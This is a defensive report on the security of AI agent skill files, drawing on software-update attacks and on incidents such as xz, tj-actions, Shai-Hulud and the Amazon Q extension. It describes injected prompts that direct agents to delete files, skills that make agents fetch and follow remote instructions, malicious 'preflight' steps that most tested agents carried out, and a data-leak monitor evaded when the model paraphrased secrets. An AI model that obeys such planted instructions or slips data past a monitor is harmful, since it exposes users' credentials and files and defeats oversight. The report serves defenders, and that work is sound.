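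Security researchers can catch malicious releases even if everyone waits seven days to install them, because they can examine a release as soon as it appears. Researchers found both Python packages. If victims made most of the discoveries, universal waiting would be a serious problem, because malicious releases might go unnoticed for longer. Companies can help by having a few testers install new releases immediately on machines without valuable credentials.

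Catalogue maintainers can delay updates without any new feature in the host program. They pin each plugin to a commit and move the pin to a new release a week after it comes out, once they have checked that the release is still up and nobody has reported a problem.

Urgent fixes need a way around the wait, because a week is a long time to leave a known flaw unfixed. The exception shouldn't depend on the author calling a release urgent, since an attacker can do that too. Before moving the pin early, someone should read the difference between the pinned version and the new one, which for Thursday's correction to quality-review is one sentence.

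## What attacks on software updates have taught

Package managers, the programs that install and update software, had trouble with stale and substituted copies long before SKILL.md files existed. In 2008, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues examined ten popular package managers in *A Look In the Mirror* and found that an attacker could exploit all of them.

The attacks didn't require a stolen password or signing key. Linux distributions deliver much of their software through mirrors, which are outside organisations' copies of the official server. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* describes a test of how hard it was to become a mirror. The researchers invented an administrator and a company and rented a server. All five distributions they tried listed it as an official mirror, and thousands of computers then contacted it, including military and government ones.

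### Why an old signature still works

Package managers already used digital signatures. A publisher computes a signature from a file's bytes and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly those bytes. A mirror therefore can't alter a signed file without detection. But an old file's signature stays valid after the publisher replaces the file, because a signature carries no information about what the publisher signs later.

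Suppose the author of quality-review signs both Monday's SKILL.md and Thursday's correction, which tells the agent to leave passwords out of its reviews. On Friday a malicious mirror sends Monday's file, and the host program finds the signature valid and installs it. If the user's laptop already had Thursday's version, this is a rollback attack. If it still had Monday's, the mirror can hide the correction from the user by continuing to send the same files, which is a freeze attack.

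The Arizona researchers give a real example of the second case. An old Debian version of the encryption library OpenSSL had a known security flaw, but the signed file list that included it was still valid. A malicious mirror could keep a computer on that version indefinitely.

The author could revoke the signing key, but this would also invalidate Thursday's file. The laptop might well have to learn about the revocation from the same mirror.

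### Four attacks and four signing roles

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for secure software updates that grew out of this research. The Update Framework's *Security* describes ten attacks and weaknesses, and these four matter most for instruction files:

| Attack | What the attacker does | TUF's counter-measure | Matching case for instruction files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary installation | Supplies any file, and the client accepts it | A signed list of approved files and their digests | A host program installs files other than the pinned ones, as in Plugin4Shell |
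| Rollback | Supplies files older than those the client has already seen | Version counters that can't go down | A laptop with Thursday's quality-review gets Monday's again |
| Indefinite freeze | Keeps supplying files the client has already seen | Expiry dates on signed statements | A mirror hides Thursday's correction from a laptop that has Monday's file |
| Mix-and-match | Combines files that were never on offer together | A signed snapshot of everything on offer | A new skill arrives with an old version of a plugin it relies on |

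TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role signs the list of keys that clients should trust for the other roles.
- The targets role signs the list of approved files, with the size and digest of each.
- The snapshot role signs a record of the current version number of every such list.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement that identifies the current snapshot, and signs a new one at frequent intervals.

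Suppose a skill registry used TUF and signed a new timestamp statement every day, valid for one day. Monday's statement is number 40 and Friday's is number 44. One laptop last checked on Thursday, so it has stored number 43. If a mirror sends it Monday's statement on Friday, the host program refuses the update because 40 is lower than 43.

A second laptop last checked on Monday, so it has stored number 40. When the mirror sends number 40 again on Friday, the counter doesn't help, because an unchanged number normally means that nothing is new. But the statement with that number expired on Tuesday, and the mirror can't produce a later one without the timestamp key, so the host program can report a possible freeze. The laptop still doesn't have Thursday's correction, because an attacker who controls the connection can always block an update, but the user knows that something is wrong. Auggie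 only logs failed updates, so its user wouldn't know.

The one-day limit sets how long a freeze can go unnoticed. A shorter limit would catch it sooner, but a brief failure of the registry's signing service would then trigger false alarms everywhere. A laptop that installs the skill for the first time has no stored counter, and neither does a container that starts each run from an image without one, so both depend entirely on the expiry date to reject old files.

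### Counters, keys and snapshots

Unlike an author's version label, TUF's counters are part of the signed lists, so signing software can raise them automatically even if the author leaves the label at 1.0.0. A commit hash or digest can't replace these counters, because a host program can't tell which of two versions is newer by comparing their hashes. It also needs the repository's history or a separate counter.

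A counter also makes it harder for a publisher to go back to an old version. In March 2024 Debian had to replace version 5.6.1 of the compression software xz with the older 5.4.5, because somebody had hidden a backdoor in 5.6.1. It published the old code as 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1 so that package managers would treat it as an update. A skill registry with counters would need to withdraw a bad skill the same way, by publishing the old text under a higher number.

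An attacker who can sign version numbers can choose a very high one, so that every later genuine release looks old. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the repository replaces the affected keys, and clients then delete the version numbers they had stored.

Separate roles limit what a thief can do with one key. The timestamp key signs automatically, so it has to be on a connected server, which makes it the easiest to steal. On its own it can't make clients accept a new file. The Update Framework's specification forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately rely on for the files they install. It also lets a role require signatures from several keys, so that one dishonest or careless person can't approve a file.

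A small plugin marketplace on GitHub usually doesn't separate these roles. If one maintainer's account can edit both the catalogue and the plugins stored beside it, that account holds all four roles. Requiring a second person to approve each change to the catalogue would be an easy partial substitute.

Snapshots matter when one skill relies on another. Suppose a second plugin starts removing passwords from every file an agent writes, so quality-review's author deletes that skill's line about passwords. A user who has the new quality-review but the old version of the second plugin then has neither protection, even though both authors signed good files. A git commit works as a snapshot of the files in one repository, but it doesn't cover a plugin in another repository.

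TUF treats the files it delivers as "opaque", regardless of their contents, so it can protect a SKILL.md as well as any program. For the same reason, it can't stop a bad file that an authorised publisher has signed. In the incidents that follow, the attackers obtained some right to change or publish the real software, so users got the harmful version from the usual source.

### event-stream: a new owner under an old name

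In 2018 event-stream's author handed the popular npm package to a volunteer. The volunteer had made a series of useful contributions and gained the author's trust, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*. In September the new owner released version 3.3.6 with an added dependency, flatmap-stream, which contained malicious code.

npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* dates the release to 9 September and the first report to npm's security team to 26 November, 78 days later. The code probably lasted so long because it did nothing on most machines. It was aimed at the developers of Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet, and became active only when they built a release. The altered wallet then looked for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and stole their keys. Copay first said that no affected version had reached the public, but later confirmed that versions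 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

Trust in an author shouldn't pass automatically to the next owner. If quality-review changed hands, its name, address and install count could stay the same, and users with automatic updates would get the new owner's first edit without knowing about the transfer. A registry could pause automatic updates after a transfer until each user, or the company's reviewer, accepts the new owner. The prompt would annoy some users when the new owner is trustworthy, but transfers are rare enough that this seems tolerable.

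Testing event-stream on an ordinary laptop would have revealed nothing, because the malicious code ran only under specific conditions. The attacker had also encrypted the code and disguised it as test data. Such a condition is slightly easier to detect in a skill, because the model has to be able to read "only in this company's repositories", so a reviewer usually can too.

### xz: a release that differed from its repository

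The attacker behind the xz backdoor spent more than two years on the attack. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The project's only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer who had said publicly that he had little energy for it. Several people, probably invented for the purpose, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and published a first release in March 2023.

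The XZ Utils backdoor appeared in version 5.6.0, released in February 2024. It could have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Most of the hidden code was in the public repository, disguised as binary test files that nobody would expect to be able to read. The part that activated it was only in the release archive, the package that Linux distributions download and build. Many projects add generated files to these archives, so an extra file didn't look suspicious.

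According to Tukaani, the project's own site, Jia Tan created and signed the archives, and the activating code was never in the git repository. A signature check would therefore have passed, and a reviewer could have read every commit without seeing that code.

Companies should therefore compare the files they receive with the source they reviewed. This applies to skills whenever a registry stores its own copy or an author distributes a zip archive, since either may differ from the GitHub repository that a person read. As soon as Arch Linux learned of the backdoor in xz, it began building xz from the source repository instead of the release archive.

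The developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor 33 days after the release. Like event-stream's 78 days, this is well beyond a seven-day waiting period. Even a patient reviewer would have had trouble judging Jia Tan by past conduct, because the earlier contributions were mostly real improvements. Requiring a second person to approve releases would have made the attack harder, but a project with one tired volunteer may not have one.

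### tj-actions: old versions that changed overnight

Many projects on GitHub used tj-actions/changed-files, a reusable build step that lists the files a commit has changed. On 14 and 15 March 2025, an attacker moved its version tags, v1 through v45.0.7, to a single malicious commit, according to *CVE-2025-30066 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The malicious code wrote passwords and access keys from the build into the build logs, which anyone can read if the project is public.

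In this case, a project that had chosen v1 and never updated got the same code as a project on v45.0.7, although people who deliberately stay on an old version usually expect to avoid new problems. Staying on an old version is safe only if the project names the commit or the publisher can't move the tag.

At first people believed the attack had affected 23,000 repositories. The security company Endor Labs later found leaked secrets in 218 of them, according to Centripetal. That is less than 1%, but one leaked key can be enough to start another attack.

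The attack may have begun this way. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, says that an earlier compromise of another build step, reviewdog/action-setup, may have made it possible. The agency dates that compromise to a 109-minute window on 11 March, so a team that compared its files with the originals once a day could easily have missed it.

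GitHub has since made moved tags easier to avoid. In August 2025, it let administrators require pins and block particular versions of a build step. It also said it planned to introduce immutable releases, whose tags and files nobody can change or delete. Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* reports that the maintainers of setup-uv, a build step for Python projects, stopped publishing the short tags that move with each release and cited tj-actions as the reason.

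A project's pins don't cover build steps that other steps call, because the project's own file names only the steps it calls directly. In March, GitHub (2026) announced a lock section for workflow files that would record the exact commit of every direct and indirect dependency. A mismatch would stop the workflow before any job runs. GitHub aimed for general availability in about six months.

Skill registries that store releases could adopt immutable releases with little effort. If a registry refused to accept different files under an existing label, quality-review's author couldn't have published Thursday's correction as 1.0.0. That mistake kept the correction from reaching existing Claude Code users.

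### Shai-Hulud: stolen rights to publish

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found credentials for publishing npm packages, it added itself to those packages and released new versions. In an alert that month, the US government reported more than 500 compromised packages.

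New versions of the worm have kept appearing. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the same cycle of theft and republication in several 2026 campaigns, including ChainDrop in August. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) attributes the August campaign to one compromised GitHub account, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* refers to several accounts tied to popular libraries.

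The counts also differ. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports a little over 400 packages, while TechRadar reported 1,300 on the same day. The two billion installs measure the packages' normal popularity, not how many machines downloaded an infected version. That number would be far lower if the registry removed the infected versions quickly.

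On 8 October 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm got into version 0.5.144 of the npm package tensorlake. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, reports that it looked for Claude configuration files as well as cloud credentials. It also generated valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a package was built, for the packages it infected. An attestation can be accurate even for a malicious release if the attacker controls the genuine build process. A valid attestation therefore shows whose publishing rights were used, but not who used them.

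The same variant deleted the user's home directory if the victim revoked the stolen GitHub tokens. The usual advice is to revoke stolen credentials first and clean the machine afterwards, but here responders had to disable the malware before revoking anything.

GitHub, which owns npm, responded to the first wave by shortening the life of publishing tokens and, in December 2025, revoking an older type that never expired. It also encouraged trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a named build workflow, so developers don't have to keep a long-lived token on their laptops, where it could be stolen. But Trent lists the short-lived credentials of such workflows among the worm's starting points. GitHub has since announced a public preview of rules that restrict who and what can start a workflow.

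Scanning for malware also has gaps. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September 2026 the security company Aikido found four new npm releases containing a worm payload that researchers had already documented. The payload had last appeared 111 days earlier. A registry should at least be able to block malware it has seen before.

Skill authors are exposed to the same theft. Many of them also write npm packages, and a GitHub token stolen through a package may let an attacker change the repository that holds their skills. TrojanPony's attacker used a stolen token in much the same way.

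### Amazon Q: a prompt in an official release

In July 2025 an attacker added a prompt to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that runs as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the project's build configuration exposed a GitHub token with excessive permissions, and the attacker used it to change the extension's public source code. Amazon's normal release process then shipped the change to users in version 1.84.0.

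The prompt directed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released a clean version, 1.85.0, and said that a syntax error had kept the code from running. Users were lucky, because the harmful version had already passed every step between the source code and the editor.

In the other incidents, the attacker had to write a program to do the damage. In Amazon's case, the agent already had the tools, so the attacker only had to supply instructions and a way to start it. Software companies therefore need to review changes to the prompts and instruction files in their products as strictly as changes to code. Amazon's users couldn't have protected themselves by choosing the official extension or checking its publisher, because both were genuine.

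### Where skills differ from packages

The comparison with software packages works very well for delivery, because mirrors, tags, stolen accounts and old signatures cause the same problems whether the file is a program or written instructions. It works less well for how people publish skills and what happens when an agent reads them.

Most skills have no build step, which makes it easier to check a published copy against its source. A compiled program doesn't look like its source, so comparing the two takes special preparation. A SKILL.md file in a registry should be identical to the one in the author's repository, and any extra file in the folder needs an explanation. If someone compares the two copies, the trick that hid xz's activating code would be much easier to detect in a skill.

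Skills that users install from a git branch are at a disadvantage because they have no separate release step. An npm author changes the source and then publishes a release, and npm can require a second login factor or a short-lived token at that point. With these skills, the push to GitHub is the release, so there is no later step where npm's new controls could apply. The nearest equivalent is a repository rule that requires another person to approve any change to the main branch, but a hobbyist who maintains a skill alone can't follow it.

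A harmful change can also consist of adding or deleting an ordinary sentence. Deleting the line about passwords from quality-review would leave nothing malicious in the file for a malware scanner to find, and it would not cause a crash. The xz backdoor, by contrast, was a program with bugs, which caused errors in a memory-checking tool within nine days of the backdoor's release.

*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) tested whether software could detect malicious updates to skills. The researchers created one harmless and one malicious update for each of 100 real skills. Simple rules caught all 80 malicious updates that changed the publisher, dependencies, permissions or tools. The other 20 changed only the instructions. For these, the researchers used a language model to turn the old and new text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and measured how similar their directions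 were, with 1 meaning identical.

| Similarity below which the check flags an update | Malicious updates caught | Harmless updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.65 | 100% | 2% |

These results overstate how well the check works. None of the 20 malicious rewrites scored above 0.46, so they had changed the instructions a great deal. Deleting one sentence from a long skill would probably leave the score close to 1, so the check would let the change through. The harmless updates were also artificial, because a language model had rewritten them. The experiment supports using rules for permissions and publishers, but it doesn't show that a similarity score can replace a person who reads the changed lines.

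The study also tested checks made when a registry first accepts a skill. Rules for signatures, digests and version order still admitted 52.9% of malicious submissions, and adding a language model's review cut this to 7.9%. An improvement is plausible because the rules don't check what a skill's text means. The exact figures are doubtful because the study reports 35 malicious submissions in total, and neither percentage of 35 is a whole number. The combined check also rejected two of only ten harmless skills.

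A skill also differs from a package in that a model has to interpret it. A function in a package normally does the same thing each time it gets the same input, whereas the planted AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder worked only some of the time, and more often on Codex than on Claude Code. A reviewer who tries a suspicious skill once and sees nothing happen has learned fairly little. The skill may behave differently with another model, or after a vendor updates the model the reviewer used.

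The agent's permissions make a bad sentence in a skill more dangerous, because the sentence can direct the agent to any tool the user has connected, including tools that didn't exist when the author wrote the skill. But the host program carries out the agent's tool calls and can refuse them, while a package already running inside a program is much harder to control.

Badhe and colleagues tested a monitor that marked sensitive data, blocked attempts to send it out, and refused unauthorised deletions. It stopped 200 of 250 simulated attacks. In all 50 failures, the model paraphrased the sensitive data in its own context before sending it, so the monitor no longer recognised the text. The tests used four mock tools in a fixed sequence, and a live agent could well find other routes.

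A simpler limit would have caught those 50 as well. If a task never needs to send anything out, the host program can block email and network tools for the whole session, regardless of what is in the text. An agent running quality-review on local files needs neither, so the host can block both, and a substituted copy of the skill couldn't use them to send the passwords it found to an attacker.

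## Instruction files that tell the agent to verify them

A self-verification instruction is text in an instruction file that tells the agent to check that file's version, origin or integrity. Some skill authors have written such instructions into their skills. In quality-review, it could be one line telling the agent to compare the skill's version with the one on GitHub and warn the user if they differ. An author can add this line without waiting for Anthropic or Cursor to change their programs.

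Public examples tell the agent to do one or more of four things: compare the skill's version with the latest one, compare a digest, confirm where the copy is stored or came from, or fetch a fresh copy. All four can help with stale copies, but none reliably protects against substituted ones.

### Comparing the version with the latest one

EveryInc's compound-engineering plugin for Claude Code includes a skill, ce-update, that checks whether the plugin is out of date. The skill's text, *Check Plugin Version*, has the agent run three small scripts from the plugin's own folder. One reads the version label in plugin.json on the main branch of EveryInc's GitHub repository. The other two read the installed version and the marketplace's name from the folder's path. If the labels differ, the agent tells the user which version is available and how to install it. If it can't reach GitHub, it reports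 that and stops.

This design is cautious because the agent reports but never installs anything. However, EveryInc has blocked the model from starting the skill, so the check runs only when a user remembers to run it. Like Claude Code, the check also relies on the author's version label. If a developer corrects a skill on the main branch but forgets to change the label, Claude Code skips the update and ce-update reports that the plugin is up to date.

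A collection of skills called gstack checks its version more often, at the start of every skill, according to garrytan's *gstack-upgrade*. When a newer version exists, the user can install it, turn on automatic upgrades, postpone the question or turn off the checks. Postponing silences the reminder for 24 hours the first time, 48 hours the second and a week after that.

After an upgrade, the agent continues with the skill the user originally asked for. In Claude Code, the agent may still be using the old text, because the program doesn't re-read a skill file on later turns. Upgrading a git installation also discards local edits to the SKILL.md files, such as a house rule the user had added, which gstack treats as generated files.

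Comparing labels can also cause false alarms. skills.sh's *refresh-plugin-cache*, a little-used skill for one developer's marketplace, requires an exact match, so it would report 0.3.0 as stale if the catalogue had v0.3.0. It also checks both the installed and running versions of each tool server, so it can detect a session that is still using an old server after an update. Checks that are more popular could copy this feature.

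### Why a file can't contain its own digest

A digest would reveal a changed sentence even if the label stayed the same. But an author can't in practice put a digest of the whole file inside that file. Suppose quality-review's author computes the SHA-256 digest of SKILL.md and pastes it at the end. The file is now 64 characters longer, so its digest is different, and replacing the old digest with the new one changes the file again.

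The author would need to find a value that is the digest of the file containing it. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the search would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts on average. A computer making 10²¹ attempts per second would need more than 10⁴⁸ years.

A shorter digest would make the search possible. With a digest cut to 12 characters, the search would take about 280 trillion attempts, which modern hardware can handle. But an attacker could then run the same search for a malicious file, so the digest would offer little protection.

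Authors therefore leave the file or header that stores the digests out of the calculation. A skill on git.cynarski.dev lists the digests of a plugin's files in INTEGRITY.json but leaves out that file. It also skips several folders, including those for downloaded packages, so files there can change undetected. *Aiwg Integrity Verification* stores a digest of its checksum list at the top of the list, in what it calls a "self-verifying header", which the check has to skip.

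These digest lists can catch an interrupted copy or a forgotten edit. They offer little protection against a deliberate change, because anyone can compute a digest, and a person who can edit the skill can usually edit the list too. *Skillshub prompt-agent* compares unpacked files with a list in the same temporary folder. If the list and the files came from the same server, anyone who controlled it could have changed both.

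GitHub's command-line tool stores a digest in the SKILL.md header to detect updates, not to verify the local file. The digest is git's hash of the skill's folder in the source repository. GitHub's *gh-skill-update* (2026) explains that the tool compares this hash with the repository's current one, and a difference means a newer version exists. Editing the local SKILL.md doesn't change the stored hash, so the tool can treat an altered copy as up to date. GitHub's *gh skill update* lists a separate option that downloads every skill again and restores locally modified files.

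### Confirming the location or origin

A skill can also direct the agent to check where the copy is stored. If ce-update isn't in Claude Code's plugin cache, the agent tells the user that this is normal in a local development session and stops. This avoids telling a developer to update a copy that is supposed to be different.

The gstack skill looks for copies in the user's and the project's folders. If it finds a second copy in the project, it normally replaces that copy with the newly upgraded one. If the team has chosen to use only the user-level installation, it removes the project's copy. This helps with the problem of several copies under one name.

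But a path doesn't show who wrote the files in it. If malware edits a skill inside the plugin cache, the path stays the same and the location check still passes. The marketplace name in the path is also weak evidence, because the marketplace's maintainer chose it. An attacker can also fake a statement of origin inside the file, as in the Paperclip clones, whose instructions directed agents to the attacker's copy as the only supported one.

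### Fetching a fresh copy

Some skills avoid the comparison by downloading their instructions each time. Vercel's web-design-guidelines, a skill for reviewing the design and accessibility of web pages, has little text of its own. According to skills.sh's *web-design-guidelines* (2026), the agent fetches the current guidelines from a Vercel repository before each review and applies all of them. The registry showed 840,500 installs.

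Users of this skill always get the latest guidelines, but no reviewer can approve them in advance. Pinning the skill to a commit freezes only the short text that contains the link. Vercel is a well-known company and the guidelines are in its own repository, so the main risk is probably a stolen account. Anyone who could edit the guidelines file could send instructions to every agent that runs the skill.

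Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went further by having agents fetch new instructions on a schedule. It became popular in January 2026 among users of the open-source assistant OpenClaw. A user signed up by sending their agent a link to a skill file. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, quotes the file's instruction to add an entry to the agent's list of periodic tasks. The agent was to fetch a page from Moltbook at intervals of at least four hours and follow the instructions on it.

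Willison warned of the risk that the site's owner could turn hostile or somebody could break into the site. With agents checking the site every four hours, a malicious page would reach an agent after about two hours on average, without anyone installing or updating anything. The site's front page showed 32,912 agents at the time, although some may not have kept to the schedule.

Gen Agent Trust Hub's audit *moltbook* (2026) rated one Moltbook skill a medium risk because it had the agent download new versions of the skill's files and overwrite the local ones without the user seeing them. Moltpad, a similar skill listed on moltdirectory.pages.dev, tells the agent to add a recurring version check to its own task list. If the user deletes the skill's folder, that entry stays in the list and the agent may keep fetching from the site.

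### Who can change the check

The four kinds keep their reference values in different places:

| Kind of check | Where the reference is | Who runs the check | Who can change both the skill and the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, as in ce-update | The author's GitHub repository | The agent, using the plugin's scripts | The author, or someone with the author's account |
| Digest, as in INTEGRITY.json | A file next to the skill | The agent or an automated test | Anyone who can write to the folder |
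| Location, as in gstack | The skill's own text | The agent | Anyone who can edit the skill |
| Fresh copy, as in Moltbook | No separate reference, since the agent accepts whatever the site supplies | The agent | The site's owner, or someone who has broken into the site |

Anyone who can replace the skill file can also replace the check in the first row, because the comparison is part of the skill. A substituted copy can leave the comparison out or have the agent report that the skill is current. This row looks safest because an attacker who can write to a user's laptop usually can't change the author's repository. The label on GitHub may therefore still be accurate, but an agent running the substituted copy never looks at it.

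The check also comes too late. The agent must read SKILL.md to learn that it should verify the file, and by then any harmful instructions in it are already in the model's context. The skill's description enters the context even earlier, when the session starts.

A related problem is that a stale copy contains the old check. For example, an earlier version of the ce-update skill, preserved in *Compound-engineering-plugin ce-update*, compared the installed plugin with EveryInc's latest GitHub release. This produced false alarms, according to skills.sh's *ce-update* (2026), because the marketplace supplied the main branch, which was usually ahead of the latest release.

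The earlier version also treated more than one cached version as a fault and told the agent to delete the plugin's whole cache. But Claude Code keeps the previous version for a while after an update, for sessions that are still open. The agent could therefore have told a user who had just updated correctly that the plugin was out of date, and open sessions could have lost their files.

EveryInc corrected the check in version 3.1.0 on 24 April 2026. The release notes, *github EveryInc/compound-engineering-plugin compound-engineering-v3.1.0* (2026), list three fixes to ce-update. All three were inside the plugin, so users with an old copy had to update before they could reliably check whether they needed to. An author who adds a self-check for the first time has the same problem. If quality-review's author added one but left the version label at 1.0.0, existing Claude Code users would never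 receive it.

### Programs that check their own code

Software developers have tried self-checking for decades, often to protect games and other paid programs from copying. The program computes a digest of parts of its own code while it runs, and stops if the digest is wrong. An attacker can remove the check, so developers add many hidden checks that also check one another. This can make altering the program slow and expensive, but not impossible.

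This approach doesn't work well for skill authors. The model can only run the check if it understands the instruction to do so, which means an attacker can usually find that instruction by reading the file. Rewriting a SKILL.md is also much easier than changing a compiled program.

More fundamentally, hidden checks may not examine the code that runs. In 2005, Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji showed that a modified operating system could supply a program's checks with the original code while the processor ran an altered version, so every check passed.

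The same gap can occur without an attack. If an agent computes the digest of SKILL.md mid-session, it checks the file on disk, but the model is following the text that the host program loaded earlier, and someone may have edited the file since then. To be sure that the digest matches the text the model is following, the host program would have to compute it from the same bytes that it puts into the context.

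### A check on 100 laptops

Suppose a company has quality-review on 100 laptops. The copy is current on 78 of them, stale on 20, and on the other 2 an attacker has replaced it with a malicious copy. These numbers are invented, but stale copies probably outnumber malicious ones at most companies.

The genuine skill includes a version check that catches every stale copy. In the two substituted copies, the attacker has changed this check to report success. The check therefore passes 80 laptops, including the 2 with the malicious copy. This means 2.5% of the laptops that pass are compromised, compared with 2% of all the laptops before the check.

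The check hasn't made any laptop less safe, and the company now knows which 20 copies to update. Once it updates them, 98 copies are current and 2 are malicious, so the malicious share is back to 2%. The danger is that someone will read "passed" as "safe" and look less closely at the 80 laptops than they would have without the check.

The result depends on who makes the comparison and how reliably it happens:

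| Check | Stale copies found | Substituted copies found | Laptops with no warning | Malicious share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Self-check that always runs | 20 | 0 | 80 | 2.5% |
| Self-check that the agent skips one time in five | 16 | 0 | 84 | 2.4% |
| Separate program that compares each file with the digest of the current version | 20 | 2 | 78 | 0% |

The last row assumes that the attacker can't alter the separate program or its list of digests.

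A self-check may still catch a careless attacker. If somebody adds a harmful line to an old copy but leaves the label and the check alone, the agent will report that the copy is out of date. The user may then replace it with the genuine version without ever learning that the old one was malicious. With two such copies, the second row would show no laptops with malicious copies among those that passed. But a company shouldn't count on this, because an attacker can easily remove the check.

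### Linux Mint: the download and its checksum

Linux Mint had a similar problem with a published checksum, a digest that users check their download against. On 20 February 2016, attackers broke into the project's website and changed the download links for one edition of the operating system. Hundreds of users downloaded a version with a backdoor, according to CNCF TAG Security's *Hacked Linux Mint*.

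Users who followed the usual advice and compared checksums could have been misled, and a stronger hash function would not have helped. gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* reports that the attacker had also changed the checksum on the website so the malicious files would pass. Lee, in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, explains that this is always possible when the download link and the checksum are on the same website.

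Linux Mint signed its releases, which offered a better check because the attackers hadn't obtained the developers' signing keys. But Lee found that the download page didn't mention the signatures, so few users are likely to have checked them.

A skill that keeps its digest in the same folder is less protected than Linux Mint's downloads were. Linux Mint's users compared the digests themselves, with their own software. With a self-verifying skill, an attacker can in one edit change the file, the expected digest and the instruction to compare them.

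### Codecov: a checksum kept somewhere else

A checksum worked much better in the 2021 attack on Codecov, because the attacker couldn't change it. Codecov's service measures how much of a program its tests cover, and customers' automated builds downloaded and ran a Codecov script called the Bash Uploader. The attacker found a storage key in one of Codecov's public container images and used it to alter the script so that it collected environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys.

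Codecov also published the script's digests on GitHub, and the stolen key gave no access to those. The company's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* describes how a customer computed the SHA-256 digest of the downloaded script, noticed it didn't match the one on GitHub and emailed the company. The customer ran this comparison separately, so the attacker couldn't have disabled it by editing the script.

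The first change still went unnoticed for 60 days, from 31 January to 1 April, according to CISA's *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021). Codecov later acknowledged that its documentation had not made the check easy to find. Some of the company's own integrations with other services had not been using it.

Codecov then published a more visible procedure. The check in *Validating the Bash Script on CI* (Hu, 2021) reads the version label from the downloaded script and fetches the digests for that version from GitHub. This should catch an altered script, because the attacker can choose the label but not the matching digest. But a genuine old script would also pass, so an attacker could supply an old version with a known flaw. To prevent this, the customer has to get the expected version from somewhere other than the script.

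### How self-checks can help an attacker

A substituted skill can use its self-check to look trustworthy. Suppose a malicious version of quality-review starts each review by reporting that it is verified and up to date. The user sees the same message as before, or perhaps a more reassuring one. A reviewer may also take a section on integrity as a sign of a careful author. Companies should ignore a skill's own verification messages when deciding whether to trust it.

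The second problem is that if many reputable skills have agents fetch remote text and follow it, a malicious skill that does the same will not stand out. Users may approve the network request out of habit, and a company may allow such requests for every skill. AIR's test skill in June 2026 relied on a link to outside documentation looking ordinary.

The risk of a fetch depends on what the agent does with the result. Two auditing services rated the ce-update skill differently on the same day. Snyk's *ce-update* (2026) rated it a medium risk because content from GitHub influenced the agent's actions. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *ce-update* (2026) rated it safe because the skill used the downloaded file only to get a version label.

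Gen's rating seems more reasonable for most users. The file comes from the same repository as the plugin, so someone who could change it could also put harmful instructions into the next update. But Snyk's concern is valid for users who have pinned the plugin to an approved commit. For them, the version check slightly weakens the pin, because text from the newest commit can reach the model. An author can remove most of this risk by having the script reject anything that doesn't look like a version number.

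The skill in *GBrain Self-Upgrade* tells the agent to verify it and also deals with forged update notices. The agent responds to a notice that the gbrain program prints when a newer version exists, but a stranger could put an identical notice on a web page or in another tool's output. The skill therefore tells the agent to run only one fixed upgrade command and never a command from the notice. A forged notice can then cause an unnecessary upgrade at worst, and by default the agent first confirms that the update is real and asks the user.

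This is a sensible precaution for any skill with an update check. It doesn't protect users if someone takes over the gbrain project, because the fixed command will install whatever the project publishes. A substituted copy of the skill could also leave the rule out.

### Do agents carry out such steps?

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious version of the same kind of instruction, a step that a file describes as necessary before any other work. They had six language models each write a harmless-sounding description for every one of 471 known attack commands, which produced 2,826 malicious skill files. Each file presented its command as a "mandatory preflight" step. The researchers then asked two agents to build a simple web app in a folder containing one of the files.

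| Result | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Agent stated that it would run the step, or confirmed that it had | 95.5–96.1% | 71.6–74.0% |
| Agent skipped the step without calling it unsafe or irrelevant | 3.3% | 20.0% |
| Agent refused the step as unsafe | 0.6% | 3.4% |

Across both agents, only 1.99% of runs included an explicit refusal on safety grounds. An agent that obeys a malicious preparatory step this readily would probably obey a genuine version check too, but its obedience isn't evidence that it has judged the file safe.

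The third row shows that Qwen Code skipped the step in one run out of five, and in about two-thirds of those runs it never mentioned the step. If it treated a version check in a legitimate skill the same way, the user would see no warning and might assume that the skill was current. This is only a rough guide, since the study didn't include harmless steps for comparison.

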